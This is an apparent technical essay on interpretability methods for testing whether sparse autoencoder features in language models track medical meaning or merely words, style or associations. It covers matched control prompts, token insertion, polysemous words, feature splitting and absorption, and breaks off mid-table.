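| Lay wording | His heart was racing while he sat still. / Both her feet burned and then went numb. / A purple lump came up on his shin. |
| Ordinary word, medical sense | The discharge was yellow by morning. / The culture grew nothing for two days. |
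| Invented drug | He takes plimandolol twice a day. / He takes plimandost twice a day. |
| Geological report | Samples were taken every 5 m, and no change was observed. / The upper layer was 3 cm thick and was described as dry. |

The first two groups use the same sentence frames, which suit both the medical and the legal terms. For example, a letter can describe a hematoma (a pool of blood under the skin) or an easement (a right to use someone else's land) equally well. A word that doesn't fit its sentence is surprising, and a feature might respond to that surprise instead of the term's domain. The experimenter would still have to check that each legal term matches its medical partner in frequency and token count.

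The next table gives what each rival account of a feature predicts, with "yes" where the feature should fire.

| The feature detects | Medical term | Legal term | Mere word | Lay wording | Ordinary word | Invented drug | Geology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in "tachycardia" | 1 of 3 | no | 1 of 3 | no | no | no | no |
| Many medical words | yes | no | yes | no | unclear | no | no |
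| Rare words | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Technical register | yes | yes | unclear | no | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Parts of the body | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Medical topic | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Medical meaning | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

A feature that does not fire on the legal terms detects neither rare words nor technical register. If it does fire on them, the geological sentences can be used to check which of the two it detects, because they are written in a technical register but use common words. The prompts use three different medical terms because a feature that detects a single token would fire on only one of them. If every sentence contained "tachycardia", a feature that detects only that word would look like a detector of many medical words.

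The label "responds to medical terms" literally describes that second account. It fits a feature that activates on "tachycardia" in a Scrabble game but not on "his heart was racing", although such a feature does not track medical meaning.

The lay sentences also have a flaw, since all three name a part of the body. This is a realistic problem because at least one of the features that Fraile Navarro found with exam questions may also respond to locations on the body. The sentences about a discharge and a culture name no body part, so a detector of medical topics would activate on them and a detector of body parts would not. Changing one word in a lay sentence to make "His engine was racing while he sat still" would also help.

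No prompt group separates medical topic (the setting) from medical meaning (the description of a disease, symptom or treatment), because the two always occur together. The sentence "The hospital hired a new accountant" would separate them, since it has a medical setting but no illness. Checking where a feature fires within a longer passage would also separate them, because a topic feature should stay active between the medical words.

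"Unclear" in the table means the account is too vague to predict a result, and the experimenter should settle on a prediction before looking at activations. Word order also affects where a feature can fire. When the model reaches "discharge" in "The discharge was yellow by morning", it has processed only "The" before it, so a feature for medical meaning should start to fire on "yellow" or later. Testing such ambiguous words properly requires several senses of each, and ruling out chance requires far more than 18 sentences.

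### Invented words

*Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes a way to invent words using the Wuggy generator, which produces pronounceable strings with the syllable structure and letter sequences of real English. The experimenters then discard any string that is one letter away from a dictionary word, shares a stem with one or sounds like one. Drug names need an exception to this filter because some of the invented names must share an ending with real drugs. For example, "plimandolol" has the ending of propranolol and other beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, while "plimandost" starts the same way but lacks that ending. A feature that fires only on "plimandolol" is responding to the ending. If it fires on both, the surrounding words, such as "takes" and "twice a day", may be the cause.

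A feature may also fire on an invented drug name because the name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B that fire on names about which the model can't recall facts. They asked the models about real basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The best "unknown" feature in the 2B model also fires on altered or made-up names, such as the film "20 Angry Men" and a player called Wilson Brown. The sentence "He visits Plimandost twice a year" would check whether unfamiliarity is the cause, because it uses the same invented name for a place.

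Another option is to put a familiar word where it makes no sense. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) uses sentences such as "She traded her the epicenter" to avoid tokens that were absent from the model's training data. The medical equivalent would be "He takes epicenter twice a day". Unseen tokens are less of a problem for models that split unknown words into familiar pieces, although the combination of pieces is still new.

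### Matched prompts in published feature studies

Published studies have applied these designs mainly to features for grammar, names and general subjects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the tightest matching. It tests subject-verb agreement with 32,000 prompts, built from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, with each subject and distractor either singular or plural. The correct verb form depends on the subject and not on the distractor. The researchers keep only examples that have equal numbers of tokens and corresponding words in the same positions. They select features using one set of templates and words and test them using another.

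The distractor, a change to a non-medical word, is worth copying. In the tachycardia sentence, one could change "sister" to "brother" in one version and replace the medical term in another. If both edits change the activation by the same amount, the feature is probably not responding to the medical content.

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) compute two probabilities from pairs of sentences. For each of 145 linguistic phenomena, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 counterparts edited as little as possible to remove it, such as by changing "is eaten" to "eats". The probability of sufficiency is how often a feature that is off in the counterpart turns on when the phenomenon is added. The probability of necessity is how often a feature that is on turns off when the phenomenon is removed.

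Suppose a feature is tested on 50 medical pairs and fires on only the medical sentence in 36, on both sentences in four, on only the non-medical sentence in one and on neither in nine. The feature is off in 45 non-medical sentences, and adding the medical term turns it on in 36 of them, so its sufficiency is 0.80. It is on in 40 medical sentences, and removing the term turns it off in 36 of them, so its necessity is 0.90. A feature that detects only one word would have high necessity but low sufficiency, and a single average difference would not show this.

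For English syntax in Llama 3.1 8B, the features that Jing and colleagues selected average 0.79 for sufficiency and 0.87 for necessity. These figures are probably optimistic, because they used the same pairs to select the features and to score them. They also count a feature as on when it reaches its median activation, so a feature that is zero on most texts, and therefore has a median of zero, would count as on for every text.

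Pairs can also keep the same words and change their roles. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), each of 16 names appears as the subject in some prompts and as the indirect object, the person who receives something, in others. Every name has at least one SAE feature with a mean activation of 30 to 52 when the name is the indirect object and 0 to 7 when it is the subject, a gap that the name alone can't explain. A medical version would compare "The surgeon examined the lawyer" with "The lawyer examined the surgeon". Both sentences use the same words, but only the first suggests a medical examination.

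Closely matched pairs don't guarantee that the features they identify respond only to the intended difference. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) used BLiMP's pairs to search six models, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, for features that detect grammatical errors. They ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on the ungrammatical sentences, then removed the top ones. If these features detect errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable and leave grammatical ones almost unchanged. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, removing them raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, in one model, met all of their criteria.

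Ranking features by difference may be part of the problem. A feature that fires at 55 on "tachycardia" and 50 on "malfeasance" has a larger difference than one that fires at 3 and 0 on the same words, although the second is far more selective. A report needs to include both activations for each pair as well as the difference.

*LinguaLens* and BLiMP change one thing in a text and keep the rest. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* instead keeps the content and changes the form, using 241 sets of texts, such as the same calculation written in symbols and in words. The features most specific to one form of a topic were mostly different from those most specific to another form. On average, the two groups shared only 15% of their combined members in GPT-2 Small and 18% in Gemma 2 9B. Yet across all features, texts on the same topic were more alike than texts on different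 topics. If the same holds for medicine, a medical feature may not respond to "his heart was racing" even though the model's internal state as a whole reflects the topic.

Less closely matched prompts cover a wider range of subjects. *CE-Bench* (2025) has 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, all written by GPT-4.1. The stories in a pair differ in many words at once, so it's impossible to tell which word or property changed a feature's activation. *CE-Bench* also excludes obscure and ambiguous subjects, which probably removes much specialist medical vocabulary.

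### When matching is imperfect

A common objection is that perfect matching is impossible and that attempting it produces unnatural text. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) makes the second criticism of BLiMP, whose templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged that their BLiMP generator sometimes produces sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but they argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar.

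This reply is weaker for features because an SAE sets low scores to zero. If odd wording pushes a feature's score below the cut-off in both sentences, the difference is zero whatever the feature normally responds to. A difference between unnatural sentences is therefore still informative, but finding no difference is weak evidence until natural text gives the same result.

Medical and non-medical prompts cannot be matched perfectly. "Tachycardia" is rare partly because it is medical, and no legal term matches it in frequency, token count, word parts and every association at once. The best approach is to combine several controls with different flaws. Template pairs are tightly matched but stilted. Passages from geology journals are natural but differ from medical ones in many ways. Scrambled sentences keep the vocabulary but are unnatural. If a feature passes all three tests, none of these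 flaws alone can explain the results.

Averaging the results across controls would lose this advantage. Suppose a feature's firing rate on medical text exceeds its rate on three controls by 90, 85 and 10 percentage points. The average gap is 62 points, but the feature fires almost as often on the third control as on medical text, so whatever those two share could explain nearly all of its response. Ferrando and colleagues faced a similar problem and judged each feature by its worst result across players, films, cities and songs. The same rule suits a set of controls, where the worst result is the smallest gap.

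Combining controls fails if they share a flaw, for instance if every medical sentence contains "patient" and no control does. It can also miss a feature that needs two cues together. A feature for rare words with Greek parts would not activate on "malfeasance", which is rare but not Greek, or on "hypotenuse", which is Greek but more common, so it would pass both controls despite being unrelated to medicine. Catching it requires a word such as "pericarp", which is both rare and Greek, so at least some controls have to match the medical terms on several properties at once. Even then, passing the controls can't confirm a description of a feature, although failing them can refute it, as Gardner and colleagues say of contrast sets in general.

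## Whether a feature follows the word or its meaning

A feature that fires only on the token "patient" would fire on most clinical notes and few football reports. Whether this makes it a medical feature depends on the claim. The claim that it responds to medical vocabulary would be partly right, because "patient" is a medical word, but only one of thousands. The claim that it tracks medicine as a subject would be wrong, because the feature doesn't fire on medical passages that lack the word.

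Which words count as lexical confounds also depends on the claim. If the claim is that a feature responds to medical vocabulary, the confounds are words that often accompany medical terms without being medical themselves, such as "presented" or "daily". If the claim is that it responds to medical subject matter, any single word can be a confound, even "tachycardia". Meaning still matters a little for the vocabulary claim, because a feature that also fires on "patient" in "be patient with your sister" is detecting a spelling rather than a medical word.

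### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

Ma and colleagues developed a test for features that seem to detect reasoning, and most of it also applies to medicine. Text that reasons step by step often contains words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature could separate it from ordinary text by detecting one of these words. The study covers 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The 14 main ones use Gemma 3 4B and 12B at layers 17, 22 and 27, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for reasoning, at layer 19. The datasets are s1K, which has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and General Inquiry, which has 6,000 questions and answers from many fields.

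In each combination, the researchers took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d between reasoning text and general web text. For each feature, they averaged the activation on each token across all its occurrences in the reasoning text, then ranked the tokens by this average. They did the same for pairs and triples of tokens.

They then added the top-ranked tokens to web text that contains no reasoning. In some versions, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted two pairs or one triple at random positions, or inserted single tokens together with the words that usually precede them. A feature that detects reasoning should barely respond to these changes, because a few added tokens don't make the text contain reasoning.

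Each feature is placed in one of four classes by the size of its reaction, again measured by Cohen's d. A feature is "token-driven" if d is at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" if it is from 0.5 to 0.8, and "weakly token-driven" if it is from 0.2 to 0.5. It is "context-dependent" if d is below 0.2 or the change is not statistically significant. The class is based on the largest effect across all the ways of inserting tokens, so a large reaction to just one of them is enough to make a feature "token-driven".

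| Model and layer | Dataset | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | General Inquiry | 33 | 8 | 15 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | s1K | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | General Inquiry | 47 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| DeepSeek 8B, layer 19 | s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek 8B, layer 19 | General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |

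Across the combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features reacted to inserted tokens, but this includes small effects. The token-driven class alone ranges from 23% to 66%. The result is strong for Gemma 3 4B on mathematics, where about two-thirds of the features react strongly to a few tokens, and much weaker for layer 22 of the 12B model, where more than half don't react.

### Searching for counterexamples

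A feature that doesn't react to inserted tokens may still depend on a longer phrase or a style. To test for this, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples to up to 20 context-dependent features in each combination. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and some texts that strongly activated it, with the feature's activation at each token, and proposed a description of what the feature detects. It then wrote texts that fit the description but contain no reasoning, and paraphrased the original texts while keeping their reasoning.

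The thresholds depend on the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. If that maximum is 60, a text without reasoning counts as a false positive when the feature's activation on it exceeds 30, and a paraphrase counts as a false negative when the activation stays below 3. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had found three of each.

None of the 248 features tested this way passed, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many fired on openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others on the formal phrasing of exam solutions, such as "We are given".

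This is good evidence that the features don't strictly follow reasoning, but it doesn't show how often they fail. The stopping rule doesn't distinguish three false positives in five attempts from three in 50, though the first would mean that a feature is easy to trigger falsely and the second might mean that it is fairly reliable. Gemini also made the final judgment on descriptions and counterexamples it had written itself. Running the same procedure on something known to follow meaning would help check that passing is possible.

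Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers pick by comparing activations on two kinds of text. Their results don't rule out that a feature could respond to both a cue and reasoning, or that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

They also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features while it answered exam questions. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 26.7%, 20.0% and 10.0% with it. Accuracy on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The lowest figure is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably damaged the answers in general. The researchers don't treat steering as a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

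### Why sparsity can favour a cue

The proposed explanation is the simplified model described earlier, in which a text's internal state combines a stable cue with a component that varies with the wording. Ma and colleagues prove how quickly the varying component disappears. Suppose it has total size $b$, spread at random over $m$ perpendicular directions, and the L1 penalty has weight $\lambda$. The share of its energy (its squared size) that survives is, on average, at most

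$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

If $\lambda$ is half of $b$, the limit is 48% for 16 directions, 5% for 64 and 0.3% for 144. A cue of size $a$ keeps an activation of $a - \lambda/2$ no matter how many directions the rest of the text uses. An SAE can therefore keep a cue such as the word "wait" while losing nearly all the variation in how people reason.

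The corresponding limit for a TopK SAE is much looser. With 100 active features and 4,000 directions, up to about half the energy can remain. The Gemma dictionaries in the experiments use JumpReLU, which neither theorem covers, but its cut-off for each feature should also remove many small activations.

The argument predicts that an SAE will keep whatever stays the same across many texts. In medical text, this could be the word "patient" or the subject of medicine itself. If a model represents "this text is about medicine" along a single direction, whatever the illness and the wording, then sparsity favours a feature for the subject too. The theorem doesn't establish whether small models have such a direction, so that has to be tested empirically.

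### The same tests on a medical feature

The result for reasoning therefore can't be assumed to hold for medical terms. The two cases also differ because adding "tachycardia" to a web page makes it a page that contains a medical term, while adding "wait" doesn't make it an example of reasoning. A feature labelled "responds to medical terms" should fire on the page with "tachycardia", so counting this activation as a failure would be a mistake.

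The reason for suspicion does apply to medical features, since researchers often find them in the same way, by comparing two kinds of text.

A medical version of the test could start with 1,000 medical passages and 1,000 others, and take the 100 features with the highest d. A quick first check is to measure the share of each feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. Ma and colleagues, in another of their measurements, used this share to compare layers in Gemma 3 4B and found that the middle layers depend least on particular tokens. If most of a medical feature's activation falls on "patient" and "patients", the feature is probably a word detector.

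For the remaining features, the experimenter would insert three kinds of words into fresh non-medical passages:

- the feature's own top tokens, such as "patient", "diagnosed" and "mg"
- medical terms that are not among its top tokens, such as "neuropathy" and "hematoma"
- non-medical words that are equally rare and split into as many tokens, such as "easement"

The second group shows whether a feature detects only a few words or medical vocabulary more generally, which inserting only the top tokens cannot show. The third group shows how much of the feature's response comes from inserting any odd word into a sentence. The mean activations below are invented.

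| Feature | Unchanged text | Top tokens added | Other medical terms added | Rare words added | Medical passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 28 | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| F | 2 | 30 | 26 | 3 | 32 |
| G | 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 30 |

Feature E detects a few words, F detects medical vocabulary in general, and G seems to need more than isolated words. Yet if the standard deviation is 5 for all three, adding the top tokens gives G a d of 1.0, and all three features count as token-driven. A better measure is the share of the gap between unchanged text and medical passages that the inserted words close. The top tokens close 5 of 28 points for G, or 18%, compared with 93% for F and 100% for E.

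Even a feature that tracks a passage's subject might activate a little more when a medical word is inserted, since a football report that mentions neuropathy is slightly more about medicine than one that doesn't. Medical words at the start of a passage can have a larger effect, because the model may treat them as a heading and process everything after them as medical. The experimenter should therefore record whether the feature peaks on the inserted word or later.

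The counterexample search would then test Feature G. If a language model proposed that the feature detects the opening of a case report, the model could test this with the sentence "A 40-year-old bridge presented with cracks in two of its piers". A strong activation would count against both medical claims, because the sentence has neither medical vocabulary nor a medical subject. The report should give the number of attempts and successes so that readers can see how often the search finds a counterexample.

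### One word with several meanings

Inserting words shows whether a word is enough to make a feature fire. Ambiguous words can show whether the feature distinguishes the word's meanings, since the token stays the same and only the context changes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share an everyday word, such as "space". In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. In the other half, it has different meanings, as in outer space and the space between someone's teeth. Every target word is a single token in GPT-2 Small.

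For each sentence, they found the SAE feature with the highest activation on the target word. If features follow meaning, this top feature should stay the same when the word's meaning stays the same and change when the meaning changes. The table shows how often the top feature stayed the same in three published dictionaries. I calculated these rates from the paper's recall and specificity.

| Model and layer | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meanings, same top feature | Accuracy |
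|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, the word's meaning made almost no difference to the top feature, and accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. GPT-2 Small did better, but its top feature stayed the same in most pairs with different meanings.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on GPT-2 Small. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 60% with 6,144 features to 67% with 49,152, then fell slightly with twice as many. In one JumpReLU dictionary, the top feature followed the word almost regardless of context. It was the same in 99.5% of the pairs with the same meaning, and the dictionary's precision of 50% implies about the same share for pairs with different meanings.

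Deeper layers separated meanings more often, with the improvement starting around layer 6 of 12. This makes sense, because the model needs several layers to combine a word with its context. However, a dictionary can also separate meanings often because its top feature is erratic. One that picked its top feature at random would separate nearly every pair, whether the meanings were different or the same.

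These results suggest that a feature which peaks on "discharge" in hospital notes may well also peak on it in "an honourable discharge from the army". The model could still have a feature for the clinical meaning, because the test uses only the strongest active feature, and in one of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries about 531 were active at a time. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

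To test a particular medical feature, it is better to read that feature's own activation on the ambiguous word, in sentences that put the context first:

- "The wound was red and leaking a yellow discharge."
- "The surgeon signed the forms for her discharge."
- "The sergeant received an honourable discharge."
- "The storm ended with a violent electrical discharge."

A feature for medicine as a subject should fire on "discharge" in the first two sentences and not in the other two. If it fires only in the first, it may represent bodily fluids or symptoms. A feature that fires in all four follows the word rather than its meaning.

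The same problem can make a general feature look medical. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, ran Gemma 2 2B on hospital discharge summaries and found that feature 14880 in layer 12 often fired on mentions of heart valve replacements and tube changes. Neuronpedia labels this feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". Another feature, labeled as relating to highway development, fired on words such as "bypass".

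Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels from the clinical notes. It relabeled the vehicle feature as "medical procedures, interventions, or replacements" and the highway feature as blood flow and access to blood vessels. They conclude that labels should be specific to the domain, which is sensible for someone reading hospital notes. But the new labels are no better than the old ones as evidence of what the features detect, because each set comes from only one kind of text. Feature 14880 probably responds to replacement in general. If so, it should fire on "the mechanic replaced the valve" and "the surgeon replaced the valve", but not on "the surgeon removed the appendix".

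### Features that follow an association

A feature can also fire on many different words that share no meaning, because the words tend to occur together in the training data. Ahsan and Wallace found an example when they looked for features that predict a patient's recorded race. They max-pooled each feature over a discharge summary and trained a linear probe to distinguish Black patients from white ones. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. They tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in each model the most predictive feature had a label about African-American identity. On its own, that feature gave an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

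In the 2B model, the feature labelled "mentions of Black patients" fired strongly on "Black" and "African-American". It also fired on preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients, and on incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine use. The label fits some of these firings but leaves out the stereotype that links them to the others. The feature does not follow a particular word, because it fires on such different terms, or the label's meaning, because it fires on "cocaine".

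Steering suggests that the association affects the model's output. Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and by 80 in the 9B model. Strengthening features for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the 2B model and 9 points in the 9B model. None of the explanations the models wrote under steering gave race as a reason.

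Removing the feature had a much smaller effect on realistic tasks than on simple ones. When the 2B model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black, and removing the feature reduced this to 46%. But when the models judged real patient notes or decisions about pain relief, removing a whole set of race features changed the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. This may be because race is more entangled with clinical concepts in longer texts.

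The study covers mainly Gemma 2 and notes from a single hospital. Its list of associated terms comes from the feature's strongest examples, so the study doesn't show how often the feature fires on "cocaine" when nothing else in the note suggests race. Inserting the word into otherwise identical notes would help settle this.

Medical features could have similar associations. Words such as "insurance", "elderly" and "ward" often appear near medical terms, and a feature that fires on these words as well as on medical terms might still pass a test with many different medical words. Controls should therefore include such words in passages that aren't about illness.

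### Training features to persist

These findings may reflect how researchers train SAEs rather than what language models represent. A standard SAE treats every token separately, although the subject of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) changed the training to use this continuity. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

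A Temporal SAE divides its features into a high-level group, with 20% of them, and a low-level group with the rest. The high-level features must reconstruct the model's internal state as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level features help to reconstruct what is left. An extra term in the training loss makes the high-level activations at neighbouring tokens similar. For text $i$ in a batch of $N$, its main part is

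$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level activations at token $t$, and $s$ measures the similarity of two lists. In a batch of four texts, if a token's list has a similarity of 0.9 to that of the previous token in its own text and 0.1 to those from the other three, the loss is 0.85. If all four similarities are 0.9, the loss is 1.39, so features that are always on do not help reduce the loss. The training uses no subject labels, medical or otherwise.

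Bhalla and colleagues trained probes to identify the subject of exam questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects, including professional medicine. The probes used between one and 20 features, or all of them. Probes using features from Temporal SAEs did significantly better than those using features from two other kinds of SAE, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. In Pythia-160M, replacing the extra term with a simpler penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy in identifying subjects by seven percentage points.

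This is reasonable evidence that the high-level features carry more information about the subject. The smoother activations are weaker evidence, because the training directly encourages them. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest jump in activation between neighbouring tokens averaged 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka SAE, which divides its features similarly but has no training term for persistence.

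Like subject, a formal style, a language and a page layout stay the same from token to token, so the training should favour features for them too. The MMLU test doesn't separate subject from these other properties well, because questions in professional medicine often describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, and a probe could recognize this format rather than the subject.

Another experiment by Bhalla and colleagues shows how this can happen. A feature for "legal and formal language" was more active in chatbot responses that human raters had rejected than in ones they had chosen. The researchers traced the difference largely to length, since rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38.

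Persistence can also cause false positives. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, some features kept firing after the subject had changed. If a medical question comes before a mathematics question in the same prompt, a medical feature may still be active during the mathematics question, and max-pooling over that question would count the activation as a response to mathematics. Each test passage should therefore have its own prompt.

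The evidence on individual medical features comes mostly from steering. When Bhalla and colleagues strengthened feature 1167, labelled "medical case reports", Gemma 2 2B continued the words "We find" with a description of a 40-year-old man who had kidney failure and diabetes. At higher strengths, it wrote about kidney cysts and then about a 42-year-old smoker. Strengthening a feature for "medical research studies" in the Matryoshka SAE produced text about electrons at the lowest strength, urinary infections in children at the middle strength and repeated digits at the highest.

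Feature 1167 is clearly the better one for steering, but this shows its effect on the output, not what makes it fire. Its outputs share both a medical subject and the style of case reports, and its name suggests the same ambiguity.

The feature numbers also cast doubt on whether the high-level group, which is meant for meaning, follows meaning. If the published numbers follow the order in the paper, this group ends at about 3,200. It would then include feature 1167 but not the features for "vaccines" (10213) or "metastasis and related disease concepts" (13380). It would also include feature 2322, labelled "words related to Colorado or colon", which seems to follow spelling because the two words have little in common except their first letters.

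Temporal SAEs therefore seem to represent subjects better overall, but none of these experiments shows that a particular medical feature follows the topic rather than the words or the style. A direct test would be to run feature 1167 on a bridge inspection written like a case report and on a patient's own account of an illness. If the feature follows the topic, it should activate on the patient's account but not on the bridge inspection.

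## Medical wording that a feature misses

A feature can pass every test of selectivity and still fail to fire on most medical text. Suppose a feature fires only on the phrase "myocardial infarction", the clinical name for a heart attack. The sentences below could all describe the same event.

| Sentence | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|
| He had a myocardial infarction in May. | yes |
| He had an MI in May. | no |
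| He had a heart attack in May. | no |
| A clot blocked one of his coronary arteries in May. | no |
| In May it felt as if someone were standing on his chest. | no |

The feature never fires on football or law, so its precision is 100%, although it misses four of the five sentences.

A feature's sensitivity is the share of texts fitting its description on which it fires. (Medical testing uses the word in the same way, for the share of people with a disease who test positive.) Sensitivity depends on the description, so this feature has a sensitivity of 100% for "the phrase 'myocardial infarction'", 20% for "heart attacks" (judging by these five sentences), and close to zero for "medical text". If the description is a whole domain, sensitivity is the same as the recall $r$.

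### New text that resembles a feature's own examples

When a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its label, either the feature fires inconsistently or the label is too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these explanations by testing features without labels. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 passages that activate it: the ten strongest, and five more sampled with a preference for strong activations. GPT-4.1 mini read these passages and wrote ten new ones with the same traits. For a feature that fires on "watermelon", the new passages included a sorbet recipe and a birthday eating contest. A feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

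Their most detailed results come from a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that met their criteria. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, yet 82 of them fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Chance can't explain this, because if all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 90% and the passages were independent, only about two would fire on half or fewer. Still, most of the interpretable features did reasonably well, with about 94% firing on more than half.

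The low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, human raters compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features. But eight interpretable features scored zero, and for three of them the cause may be that the new passages put the target word so early that it had little or no context before it.

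Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. For Gemma 2 2B, it dropped from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven kinds of SAE trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

These averages cover only common features that don't need much context. The researchers left out any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and any that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its examples when they shortened the text. This removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% from the million-feature ones. A feature for a disease that comes up five times per million tokens would have about ten passages, so it would fall below the cutoff.

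The method also can't detect the problem with the "myocardial infarction" feature. All the feature's examples contain that phrase, so the new passages would too, and the feature would probably score 100%. To measure how much of medicine a feature covers, the experimenter has to supply wording that the feature's examples lack, as Ma and colleagues did when they used paraphrases to test for reasoning.

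### Feature splitting

One reason a feature may cover little of a domain is that a larger dictionary has room for narrower features. Suppose the model's internal state for any word that names a medical condition contains one direction shared by all conditions and another for the particular kind (infection, tumour or fracture).

A dictionary with room for only one feature here does best by learning the direction that all three kinds of condition share. The feature fires on all three, but the reconstruction leaves out whatever distinguishes them. A dictionary with room for three features can learn one for each kind, with a direction that combines the shared part and the part specific to that kind. Each word still needs only one active feature, and the reconstruction is more accurate, so training produces three narrow features instead of the broad one, an effect called feature splitting.

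In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature splitting with first letters instead of medicine. Every word has a known first letter, so nobody has to judge whether a feature should fire. They found two features for the letter L in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L".

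They detect splits with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe that can use only $k$ features. Its score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If adding a feature raises F1 substantially, the concept is probably split between features. *Tree SAE* (2026), a later study of feature hierarchies, gives a rise of more than 0.03 as the usual cut-off. In the medical example, suppose the three kinds of condition are equally common and each narrow feature detects its own kind perfectly. The infection feature alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. Adding the tumour feature raises F1 to 0.8, and adding the fracture feature raises it to 1.

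Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, because the narrow features are easy to identify. For a medical claim, though, splitting means that testing only one feature can understate what the dictionary covers. The infection feature misses two-thirds of the conditions, all of which are covered by the three features together.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The broad feature remains in the dictionary but doesn't fire on certain cases because a narrower feature fires on them instead.

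Chanin and colleagues trace this to the sparsity penalty. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the direction for medical conditions and $\mathbf{e}$ an extra direction for fractures. The two are perpendicular and have length 1. The internal state is $\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{e}$ for a fracture and $\mathbf{d}$ for any other condition. An SAE can reconstruct the fracture state exactly in two ways.

| Features that fire on a fracture | Number active | Sum of activations |
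|---|---|---|
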